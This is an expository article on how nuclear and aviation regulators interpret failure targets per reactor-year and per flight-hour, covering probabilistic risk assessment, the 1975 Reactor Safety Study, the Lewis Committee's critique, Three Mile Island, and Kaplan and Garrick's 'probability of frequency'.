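# How nuclear and aviation regulators interpreted failure targets per reactor-year and per flight-hour

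## What a failure rate per reactor-year or per flight-hour can mean

Nuclear and aviation regulators set failure targets, which state how rarely an accident or failure should happen. The best-known nuclear target is that core damage (severe damage to the fuel in a reactor) should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The best-known aviation target is that each kind of catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Both rates are too low to check by watching one plant or one aircraft. A reactor runs for some decades, and by the end of 2013 all US reactors of the standard water-cooled type had together run for about 3,840 years. Engineers instead calculate a rate from a model of the system and the failure records of its parts, and regulators compare that rate with the target. In nuclear power this calculation is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA),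 and its main result is the core damage frequency (CDF). The observed rate, which is the number of accidents in service divided by the total reactor-years or flight-hours, may differ from the calculated one.

### Rates, fleets and probabilities

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and a flight-hour is one aircraft flying for one hour. The expected number of accidents in a fleet is the rate multiplied by the fleet's total reactor-years or flight-hours. A fleet of 100 reactors accumulates 100 reactor-years each calendar year, so at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one in 10,000), it has 0.01 expected accidents a year, or one per century. The same arithmetic applies to aviation once the regulator has fixed how to average the risk over a flight. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year flies a billion hours in a century, so a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour also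 has one expected occurrence per century.

"Expected" here means a statistical average. The usual model, the Poisson process, has events arriving independently of one another at a constant rate λ, and the probability of at least one event over an exposure T is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of one per century, the chance of at least one in a given century is about 63 percent. The chance of none is 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is 26 percent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a plant that loses its outside electricity supply at a rate of 0.05 per year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but the losses come in irregular clusters, and a long quiet spell does not make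 the next one due. At 10⁻⁴ per year the average gap is 10,000 years, which the guide calls a theoretical concept. It is used as an input to other calculations.

When the product λT is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one event. A product of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00995, and a product of 0.1 gives 0.095, which is about where Siu and colleagues stop using the product as an approximation. This is why people in the field switch freely between "rate" and "probability". *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of national practice, describes core damage frequency as a probability per reactor-year, while the NRC staff define a frequency as an average number of events per unit of time. The difference is negligible for one reactor in one year, but if a fleet's expected number of events over a century is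 1, the probability of at least one is 0.63.

Fleet figures also depend on the model's assumptions. Siu and colleagues add up the calculated core damage rates of all US plants and get roughly 5×10⁻³ per year, which means a 0.5 percent chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the country next year and 5 percent over ten years. These figures hold only if the plants stay as they are, and the staff say they will not. The assumption that reactors fail independently can also be wrong. In 2011 one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, which would be practically impossible in a model of three unconnected reactors.

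### Event trees and fault trees

The calculated rate comes mostly from two kinds of diagram. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each later point where a safety system or operator may succeed or fail. A fault tree works backward from a failure through the ways it could have come about, until it reaches parts with failure records. Xing and Amari, in a chapter on fault tree analysis, class the forward method as inductive and the backward one as deductive.

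In this example, a plant has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can cool the reactor when outside power fails. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, except the 0.05 per year for loss of outside power. The fault tree starts from "no emergency power". Both diesels must fail for this to happen, so the top of the tree is an AND gate. Below it, each diesel has its own OR gate, because a diesel can fail either by not starting or by starting and then stopping. Each of these has a probability of 0.01. Small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, so each diesel fails with probability 0.02. Assuming the diesels fail independently, their probabilities multiply at the AND gate, so both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

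The event tree uses this result to calculate the rate of a sequence of failures. Outside power fails 0.05 times a year, and both diesels fail with probability 0.0004. Suppose that one time in ten the operators fail to restore power before the core overheats. The rate for the sequence is then 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 2×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. A full assessment repeats this for thousands or even millions of sequences and adds up the rates of those that end in core damage.

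Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate makes such numbers so small, but this is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a technician sometimes makes the same maintenance mistake on both diesels, and this disables the pair with probability 0.002. Each diesel still fails with probability 0.02, so its own failure record looks the same as before. But the probability of losing both is now about 0.0023, nearly six times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also makes adding a third diesel much less useful. With independent failures, a third diesel would cut the probability of losing all emergency power by a factor of 50. If the same technician repeats the mistake on the third machine, the cut is about 14 percent. Current nuclear assessments include explicit terms for common causes, but an analyst can add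 a dependence to the tree only after thinking of it and finding some data on it.

### Three readings of one sentence

People can agree on every step of the calculation behind "This reactor has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year" and still disagree about what the sentence means, and so about what would show it to be wrong.

On the frequency reading, the sentence describes how often core damage happens over a large number of reactor-years. It cannot describe this reactor's own record, because over forty years of operation no accidents gives a rate of zero, one accident gives a rate of 0.025, and no possible count gives 10⁻⁴. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes one response, which is to use the rate that would emerge if the trials went on forever, and notes that this gives up the main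 attraction of the frequency view, its basis in actual counts. The other response is to pool this reactor with comparable ones. About one accident per 10,000 reactor-years across those plants would then support the number, and a clear excess would count against it. A single accident is weak evidence, because even at a true rate of 10⁻⁴ there is almost a 10 percent chance of at least one within 1,000 reactor-years.

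Pooling raises the question of which plants are comparable. The worldwide estimates that Siu and colleagues collected range from about 10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻³ per reactor-year, a factor of twenty, depending largely on which reactors and accidents each analyst counted. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner from 2010 to 2014, illustrated the problem with the example of US presidents. Four assassinations in 211 years give a yearly risk of 0.019, some 48 times that of a firefighter, but he denies that a modern president faces this risk, because presidential protection has changed since 1865. The NRC staff make the same objection to pooled reactor statistics, since plants differ and have changed over time. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, disagrees. He finds the accident record sufficient to reject the industry's calculated rates at a very high confidence level, and reports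 that the result holds under reasonable assumptions about how safety varied. The staff's objection is a stronger reason not to apply a world average to one plant than it is to set aside a large gap between the record and the calculations. Siu and colleagues accept that such a gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

The propensity reading takes the sentence to describe a physical tendency of this particular plant, much as "this glass is fragile" describes the glass whether or not anyone drops it. The *Core damage frequency* entry in the NRC's public glossary seems to fit this reading, since it defines the term as a likelihood "given the way a reactor is designed and operated". Evidence for the number is then anything that shows how the plant works, such as test results, maintenance records and the failure histories of its pumps and diesels. The staff think pooling is approximately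 valid for components, even though they reject it for whole plants. If an inspector discovers the technician's repeated mistake, the number was wrong all along, although no accident has happened. If the operator adds a third diesel with its own maintenance crew, the true number falls that day.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as the plant, because the tendency to fail depends on which features are specified. A diesel with a worn bearing has a higher tendency to fail than diesels of its type in general, and somebody who knew the state of every part might be able to predict whether it will start tomorrow. Analysts choose which features to hold fixed and which to treat as random, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that no fundamental principle dictates the choice. Philosophers also disagree about the propensity reading as a whole. Mario Bunge's *Four concepts of probability* defends propensity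 as mathematically unobjectionable and as the concept that science uses. Watson's *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis* (1994) argues that treating a safety analysis as the measurement of a physical property fits none of the standard philosophical theories of probability.

Watson's alternative is the degree-of-belief reading, in which the sentence describes how strongly the evidence leads an assessor to expect core damage. The classic way to make this precise is a betting price. An assessor who holds 10⁻⁴ for the coming year would consider one cent a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the core is damaged that year. The assessor should use all relevant evidence, including accident statistics and diesel tests, and update the number by the rules of probability as new evidence arrives. The inspector's discovery therefore makes the old number out of date,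 though it may have been reasonable the day before. An accident does not refute the number either. Signs that the assessor ignored evidence or reasoned inconsistently do count against it, as does a record of similar judgements that turned out badly calibrated (for example, a set of "one in a hundred" failures that happened one time in ten). Assessors can obtain such a record for diesels but not for core damage.

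This reading is a problem for a regulator because two competent assessors can hold different numbers for the same plant, and the basic rules of consistent belief don't determine which is right. Watson accepts this and treats a safety analysis as a tool for argument. But he also grants that the physical reading is useful for comparing installations with standards, which is the purpose of a failure target.

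Whether a failure rate is read as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief affects how one interprets even a routine update. In the mid-1990s, calculated rates for US plants implied roughly 10⁻² core damage accidents a year for a fleet of 100. The later figure is about half that, and Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to changes in the plants and partly to better modelling. Only the changes in the plants lowered the physical tendency, because better modelling lowers what assessors believe the risk to be and leaves the reactors as dangerous as before.

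### Not knowing the rate

In practice, nuclear analysts combine the readings. They separate randomness in events, which they call aleatory uncertainty, from ignorance of the rate, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The number of times a pump will fail in its next 100 starts is a matter of chance, even to someone who knows its failure rate exactly. The rate is a fixed quantity that the analyst does not know but can estimate more precisely with more data. Aven (2010) calls this the "probability of frequency" approach, because analysts assign degrees of belief to the possible values of an unknown frequency.

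US experience up to 2013 shows how uncertain the true accident rate can be. One core damage accident (Three Mile Island, in 1979) in about 3,840 reactor-years gives an estimated rate of about 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁴, even on the generous assumption that all the plants are alike. Ten accidents in 38,400 reactor-years would give the same estimate, but the same method would give a narrower range of about 1.4×10⁻⁴ to 4×10⁻⁴. The timing of the next accident would be just as random despite the extra data.

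An assessor who is unsure of the rate therefore has a whole distribution of possible rates, and a target is a single number. There are several ways to get from one to the other:

- The median is the value that the true rate is equally likely to lie above or below.
- The 95th percentile is the value that the assessor is 95 percent confident the true rate does not exceed.
- The mean is the average of all the possible rates, each weighted by its probability.

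The mean and median of an estimated failure rate can be far apart. Siu and colleagues work through a plant whose estimated rate has a lognormal distribution, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7×10⁻⁵ because the distribution is skewed towards high rates. If the assessor knew less about the same plant, so that the percentiles were 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, the median would still be 10⁻⁵ but the mean would rise to about 5×10⁻⁴. The plant would then meet a target of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of ten if judged on the median, but miss it by a factor of five if judged on the mean.

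The NRC compares means with its numerical guidelines, so greater uncertainty about a plant's failure rate counts against the plant. The degree-of-belief reading also supports using the mean, because when the rates are small, the mean is the assessor's probability of an accident in the next year. But the mean reflects only the uncertainty included in the distribution. Published ranges typically cover uncertainty about the model's inputs, such as a diesel generator's failure rate, and leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that an accident sequence is missing from it. Even so, in most of the older full-scope studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the 95th percentile was at least about ten times the 5th.

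### Targets, estimates and legal requirements

A figure of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year can be an estimate of a plant's failure rate, a target the regulator wants plants to meet, or a legal requirement. Recent calculated rates for US reactors run from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but a change in these estimates would not change the target. Whether a plant that misses the target has broken a rule depends on the country. Gordon and colleagues list 10⁻⁴ as the regulator's objective in the United States and as a legal limit for existing plants in Switzerland, which also has a stricter objective of 10⁻⁵. In Canada, the plant operators set the 10⁻⁴ limit for existing plants themselves. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no numerical criteria.

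So a calculated rate of 2×10⁻⁴ would exceed a legal limit in Switzerland but miss an objective in the United States. The front matter of the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* states that legally binding requirements for US plants appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. In Britain, operators must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator uses pairs of numbers to help judge whether they have. For new facilities, the risk of death to a person off the site should be no higher than 10⁻⁴ per year, and below 10⁻⁶ the regulator will generally stop pressing for improvements. A plant between the two may still have to reduce its risk further.

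## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the Lewis Committee's review

In 1975, eleven years before it adopted numerical safety goals, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of how often US reactors would melt down. The estimate appeared in the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400, which was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees on nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over in January 1975, began the study in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million.

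The government's main earlier study, from 1957, had estimated how bad a reactor accident could be but not how likely one was. In 1972 it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the likelihood, because the failure rates engineers had calculated for other complex systems were often too low to match experience. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore told Rasmussen to expect imprecise results and to set out the uncertainties.

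### Calculating the rate of an accident nobody had seen

By 1975, reactors of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was too short to rule out even a fairly high meltdown rate. If the true rate were one meltdown per 100 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 would still be 14 percent.

The team instead broke a meltdown down into smaller failures for which records existed. It explained the method with poker, where a player gets four of a kind in about one hand in 4,000. The chance of getting it in two successive hands is therefore about one in 16 million, which anyone can work out without having seen it happen. Multiplying the probabilities works for cards because shuffling makes the hands independent. Failures in a reactor may not be independent, since a single cause can produce several of them, and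 the team named these common-cause failures as the most uncertain part of its work.

The Reactor Safety Study analysed two plants in detail. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure, and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam in the reactor vessel. The trees for each plant needed a failure rate for every important pump, valve and switch, and for mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Where reactors had not run long enough to supply a rate, the team used records from other industries, and where there were none, it relied on engineers' judgement. The team assumed that nearly every rate had a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The true rate is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth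 of it.

Rasmussen's team thought rough data were adequate because, when the probabilities are this small, a conclusion about public risk can often hold despite errors of a factor of ten or more. An engineer comparing two designs, by contrast, may need errors smaller than a factor of three.

The team then applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, because the two plants' designs dated from 1966 and later reactors had to meet stricter safety requirements. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 5×10⁻⁵. For 100 reactors, that is a chance of one in 200 each year.

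### The executive summary's comparisons

Most members of the public and most policymakers who read any of WASH-1400 read only its 12-page executive summary. The team used it to compare reactors with familiar dangers. They put an American's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 from a motor vehicle accident, one in two million from lightning, and one in five billion from an accident at one of the 100 reactors. They estimated that the 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same frequency as for meteorites.

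The car figure comes from a count of 55,791 deaths in US motor vehicle accidents in 1969, in a population of about 200 million. No accident at a commercial US plant had yet released significant radioactivity, so the reactor figure came entirely from the calculation. Printing both in one column encouraged readers to interpret both as frequencies. So did a note in the main report in which the team defined a person's chance of death as the share of people who died in a given year. The team stated in the summary that it had estimated the reactor risks rather than measured them, but readers could not easily tell how much of "one in five billion" came from records and how much from engineers' opinions.

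The frequency reading also fits badly with the team's own advice. The team warned against applying its numbers to more than 100 reactors, or for more than about five years, because it expected designs to improve. A fleet that changes every few years cannot build up a million-year record, so "once in a million years" could only be the long-run frequency for an imaginary fleet that stayed as it was in the 1970s.

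Two other features of the summary made the comparison look firmer and more favourable than it was. The team put its uncertainty about the reactor probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, but the summary mentions this only in the notes under the graphs and gives no range in the passage on the likelihood of a core melt. The graphs of deaths also include only people who would die soon after the accident. Several reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities", but it did not. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team separately estimated 170 additional cancers a year in an exposed population of ten million. If that rate continued for 30 years, there would be about 5,000 cases, compared with 3,300 early deaths in the worst accident the team reported.

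### Three control rods

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group of seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It chose former critics of the study, former defenders and people who had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged that event trees and fault trees were a sound method, but that the Rasmussen team's use of them was pioneering and seriously flawed.

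Their clearest example of a flaw concerns control rods. Operators stop a reactor's chain reaction by inserting these rods into the core, and engineers call a fast emergency shutdown a scram. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in. It put the failure probability of a single rod at 10⁻⁴, based on experimental data. The probability for three rods depends on how closely their failures are linked, which the team did not know, so it made two models:

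- In the lower model, the rods fail independently. The probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹².
- In the upper model, one time in 100 when a single rod fails, they all fail. The probability is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶.

The two answers differ by a factor of a million. To get a single number, the team took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

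An ordinary average gives a very different result:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10^{-12} + 10^{-6}\right) \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The committee rounded this figure, which is 500 times the team's, up to 10⁻⁶. The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind".

The main problem is the lower model, which the committee called absurdly low. Nobody thought the rods were completely independent, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the two models on a logarithmic scale. Yet the geometric mean gives the lower model as much influence as the upper one. If the team had chosen an even less plausible lower model that gave 10⁻¹⁶, its final figure would have dropped from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹, while the ordinary average would have stayed at 5×10⁻⁷.

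### Averaging over models

The committee accepted the principle that lay behind the calculation, and set it out as a formula:

$$P = \sum_M P(M)\,Q(M)$$

Here M is a model, P(M) is the probability of failure if that model is right, and Q(M) is the probability that it is right. Q(M) cannot be calculated, so people who know the system have to judge it. The result, P, is the average of the P(M) values, each weighted by Q(M), the strength of the assessor's belief in that model.

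If an assessor considers the two control-rod models equally likely, the formula gives 5×10⁻⁷. To get the team's answer of 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the rods fail independently, rather than as the upper model assumes. Such confidence would be strange for Rasmussen's team, which claimed some experimental support for the upper model.

The team used the geometric mean because it imagined a range of possible models, with its belief spread over them in a lognormal distribution. Even if we accept that distribution, the geometric mean of two symmetrically placed bounds, here 10⁻⁹, is its median, and the formula calls for the mean. If 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the distribution is so skewed that its mean is about 7×10⁻⁶, which is higher than even the upper model's answer.

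The formula also requires the set of models to be exclusive and exhaustive. "Exclusive" means that no two models can both be right, since otherwise the assessor counts the same possibility twice. "Exhaustive" means that one of them must be right. This second requirement is harder to meet in practice, because a model missing from the list gets a weight of zero, however plausible it may be. For example, if all the rods depend on the same part, so that whenever one fails they all fail, the probability of losing all three is 10⁻⁴. An assessor who gives this third model a weight of 1 percent, and splits the rest equally between the other two, gets an average of 1.5×10⁻⁶. That is three times the previous result, and two-thirds of it comes from the third model. The committee thought it too hard in practice to draw up an exhaustive and exclusive set for a reactor, and anyone who averages over models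 of an AI system's behaviour has the same difficulty.

A shared failure of this kind had already occurred at the Kahl plant in Germany, where engineers found during a test that the scram system would not work. The manufacturer had not properly cured the plastic coating on any of the new relays in the scram circuit. NRC staff treated this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience, or 1.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance of its being present when a scram is needed is about 6×10⁻⁵. Lewis and colleagues thought this a far better analysis, although it rests on a single event. They noted that it gave a probability of scram failure four to five times higher than WASH-1400's. This gap is much smaller than the factor of 500 in the three-rod calculation, so the flaw in the method had less effect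 on the estimate for the whole safety system.

Where data are this sparse, the committee preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number. The bounds would have to be narrow enough to be useful, and analysts would have to carry them through to the final result.

### Opinions and horse races

Critics had also objected that many of the inputs to WASH-1400 were just somebody's opinion. The committee sided with Rasmussen's team on this point. It considered such judgements necessary for any numerical result, and argued that they can be accurate. It gave the example of horse racing, where the starting odds express the betting public's opinion of each horse, and over many races the horses win about as often as the odds imply.

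This defence of the degree-of-belief reading depends on the bettors' record. They see the result of every race and lose money when they are wrong. Engineers have no such record for meltdowns, but the committee pointed out that Rasmussen's team had not guessed the probability of a meltdown directly. The experts had estimated only the individual steps, and in many cases they knew those kinds of events well. The committee worried most about steps with no experience behind them, such as the rupture of a reactor's steel pressure vessel. It wanted analysts to label these clearly and take special care with any result that depended on them.

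But the combined result can be inaccurate even when the individual steps are judged well. In defence of its method, Rasmussen's team had published 50 comparisons between predicted and observed failure rates, all of which agreed within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues found that these were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate is just the known failure rate of one part. The comparisons therefore did not test whether the team could correctly combine the failure rates of many parts, where a hidden common cause would introduce errors.

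One way to check a number that rests on judgement is to follow the reasoning behind it. The committee found this extremely hard with WASH-1400, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Every member had tried to trace how the team had treated a particular subject, and had been sent from the main report to one appendix after another. The report often didn't make clear whether a probability came from an experiment, a model or an expert. The committee considered this a major failing because it made proper outside review very difficult.

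### Why a factor of five was too small

Some apparent faults mattered less than the critics supposed. Rasmussen's team had fitted lognormal curves to data that did not look lognormal, and in some cases all the data points lay on one side of the curve. The committee thought this would distort a rate by a factor of two, or three at most, which was tolerable given the other errors. It also found that the team had arbitrarily "smoothed" the probabilities of different sizes of radioactive release by adding to each one 10 percent of its neighbours' probabilities. The committee called this plain wrong, but it raised the estimated risk only slightly.

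The overall uncertainty was a more serious problem. The team had claimed to know the final probabilities within a factor of five, and the committee was sure that this was too narrow. In the control-rod calculation, the team had replaced a range of a factor of a million with a single number, which removed most of the uncertainty. The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One design feature at Peach Bottom, an automatic trip for the recirculation pumps, cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten. Many other reactors did not have it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. This undercuts the team's argument that studying two plants would overstate the risk of the rest. The committee did not have time to work out the right uncertainty range.

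The critics had also complained that WASH-1400 gave medians where readers expected means. Some readers had mistaken the medians for means and concluded that the team was predicting fewer failures than it was. The committee saw this as a labelling problem, since anyone who knows the median and spread of a lognormal distribution can calculate the mean.

That is true only if the stated spread is right, and the committee had concluded that it was not. If 5×10⁻⁵ is the median core-melt rate and the factor of five marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 8×10⁻⁵. With a factor of 20, the mean would be about 2.6×10⁻⁴. So if the team understated its uncertainty, it also understated the mean, the statistic the NRC later adopted for its safety goals.

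### The accidents that might be missing

On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was still finishing its report, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for separating the systems' cables. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. Their only remaining source of water for the reactor was a pump that was not meant for the job and was too small to do it for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

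The team had not identified fire as an important cause of meltdowns. It added an analysis of Browns Ferry in an appendix, and put the chance that such a fire would have melted the core at one in 300. Lewis and colleagues objected to how it reached this number. Four of the valves had worked until the five-and-a-half-hour mark, and the team assumed that they were equally likely to fail at any moment, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. That assumption gave them a 63 percent chance of failing sooner, when the core was hotter and the danger greater. But all four ran on compressed air from the same tank, and they stopped because the air ran out. The committee compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of fuel. The same method would give it about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

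Browns Ferry raised the question of whether the trees left out other important accidents. The team had written in the summary that its systematic approach made a significant omission unlikely. The committee replied that no event tree or fault tree can be complete, and that what matters is whether analysts can show that they have left out only small contributions. It was not convinced that the team had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that begin with human error. For earthquakes, the team had argued that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted, and had used the square-root method to estimate the probability. But an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so it can disable several systems together. Hsieh and Okrent had found in another analysis that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

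The committee could not agree on how much the accidents missing from the study might add to the risk. Some members were reassured because nobody had found a new accident sequence in the three years since publication that would double or triple the total risk. They also expected an important missing sequence to give some warning. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, the first two should happen together about 100 times for every full accident. Nobody had recognised any such warnings, except possibly Browns Ferry. These members thought unknown sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more. This argument is weakest for common causes, which can produce all the failures at once without earlier warnings.

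Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was loose in 1978, when the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. The chance of no meltdown in that time was 98.5 percent at WASH-1400's rate and still 74 percent at a rate 20 times higher. The case for the lower rate therefore rested on the calculation alone, which von Hippel did not think was reliable enough to establish it.

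### Too high or too low

The committee could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions and had no way to measure them against each other. The study had left out some accidents and treated common causes weakly, which made the figure too low. But many of the inputs reflected regulators' habit of assuming the worst, and the team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. These errors made the figure too high.

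A later report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, did estimate how far off WASH-1400's central estimate was. It agreed with the committee on most points and went further on the uncertainty, concluding that WASH-1400's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. But it found that the central estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. Applied to a core-melt rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, this gives a most likely rate of about 4×10⁻⁶ and a highest plausible rate of about 2×10⁻⁴.

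The writers worked for Science Applications, Inc., which had helped Rasmussen's team analyse its data and calculate the results of its trees. They had an interest in defending the study, which makes their admission that its error bars were much too narrow more credible. Their central estimate is harder to trust because, like WASH-1400's own figure, it depended on engineering judgements about accidents that had not happened. It also required answering the question that the committee, which included a member from EPRI, had given up on.

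### January and March 1979

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979, when its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. In 1975, its chairman at the time had called the report "soundly based and impressive".

The Commission still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. It told its staff that they could use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took account of the committee's criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. If they compared nuclear risks with other risks, they had to show the wide range of uncertainty and mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below the values set by experience, a caution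 that repeated von Hippel's dissent almost word for word.

Allowing comparisons but not absolute values makes sense if the errors affect all accidents alike. If every rate is three times too low, for example, the ranking is still correct. But an error in one part of the calculation can change the ranking. In WASH-1400, the largest share of the risk from boiling water reactors came from transients, which are disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. Lewis and colleagues noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the estimated probability of a failed scram, which the team had calculated using the square-root method.

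On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's statement, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began as a transient, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, which turned the transient into a small loss-of-coolant accident. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

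Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect this finding. The accident vindicated both the team's finding and the committee's criticism. It was stronger evidence for the team's ranking because the reactor came from a different manufacturer than either of the two plants in the study.

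The operators' part in the accident reflects less well on both the study team and the committee. The committee had listed as a weakness of the study that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, but it guessed that the team had underestimated how much operators would help.

The accident at Three Mile Island was evidence that the core-melt rate was higher than the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in some 300 reactor-years was about 1.5 percent. At ten times that rate, it was about 14 percent, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about nine to one. It counted even more strongly against the EPRI report's central estimate, which implied a chance of about 0.1 percent. But a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates, and it is unclear whether this was the event whose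 rate Rasmussen's team had calculated. The team had assumed that once a core began to melt, essentially all of it would melt and go through the bottom of the reactor vessel. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted and the vessel held.

The estimate the Commission had disowned in January covered the overall risk to the public, which also depends on how often a damaged reactor releases large amounts of radioactivity. The team had expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant, and the one at Three Mile Island killed nobody there. But nearly all the early deaths in the team's calculation came from rare accidents in which the containment building failed early, and Three Mile Island's containment stayed intact.

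## Kaplan and Garrick's probability of frequency

The Reactor Safety Study listed counted deaths and calculated deaths in one column, and people on both sides used the single word "probability" in arguing about them. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), published in the first issue of *Risk Analysis*, the risk consultants Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed using "frequency" for how often something happens and "probability" for how strongly the evidence supports a statement. An assessor can then give a probability that a frequency has a certain value, hence the name "probability of frequency".

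The word "risk" was just as troublesome. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the new Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define it. After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

### Risk as a list of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

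$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here is an invented list for one reactor:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment holds | 10⁻⁴ | $1 billion | 1.11×10⁻⁴ |
| Core melts, containment leaks slowly | 10⁻⁵ | $10 billion | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
| Core melts, containment bursts early | 10⁻⁶ | $100 billion | 10⁻⁶ |

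The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row up. Plotted against damage, these totals form a staircase. Each scenario is a category (a pipe can break in many ways, with slightly different results), so the analyst smooths the steps into what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The Reactor Safety Study's graphs of deaths were the best-known examples.

Many people define risk as probability times consequence. In the table that product is $100,000 a year for every row, so by this definition the loss of a reactor carries the same risk as a disaster a hundred times worse and a hundred times rarer. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and wanted risk described by the whole curve of probability against consequence.

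### Separating frequency from probability

Statisticians had long argued about whether a probability is the result of repeated trials or a state of someone's knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick thought both sides were right but were describing different things. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which can in principle be measured even if the trials are only imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. People need a scale for probability so that they can tell each other how strong their beliefs are.

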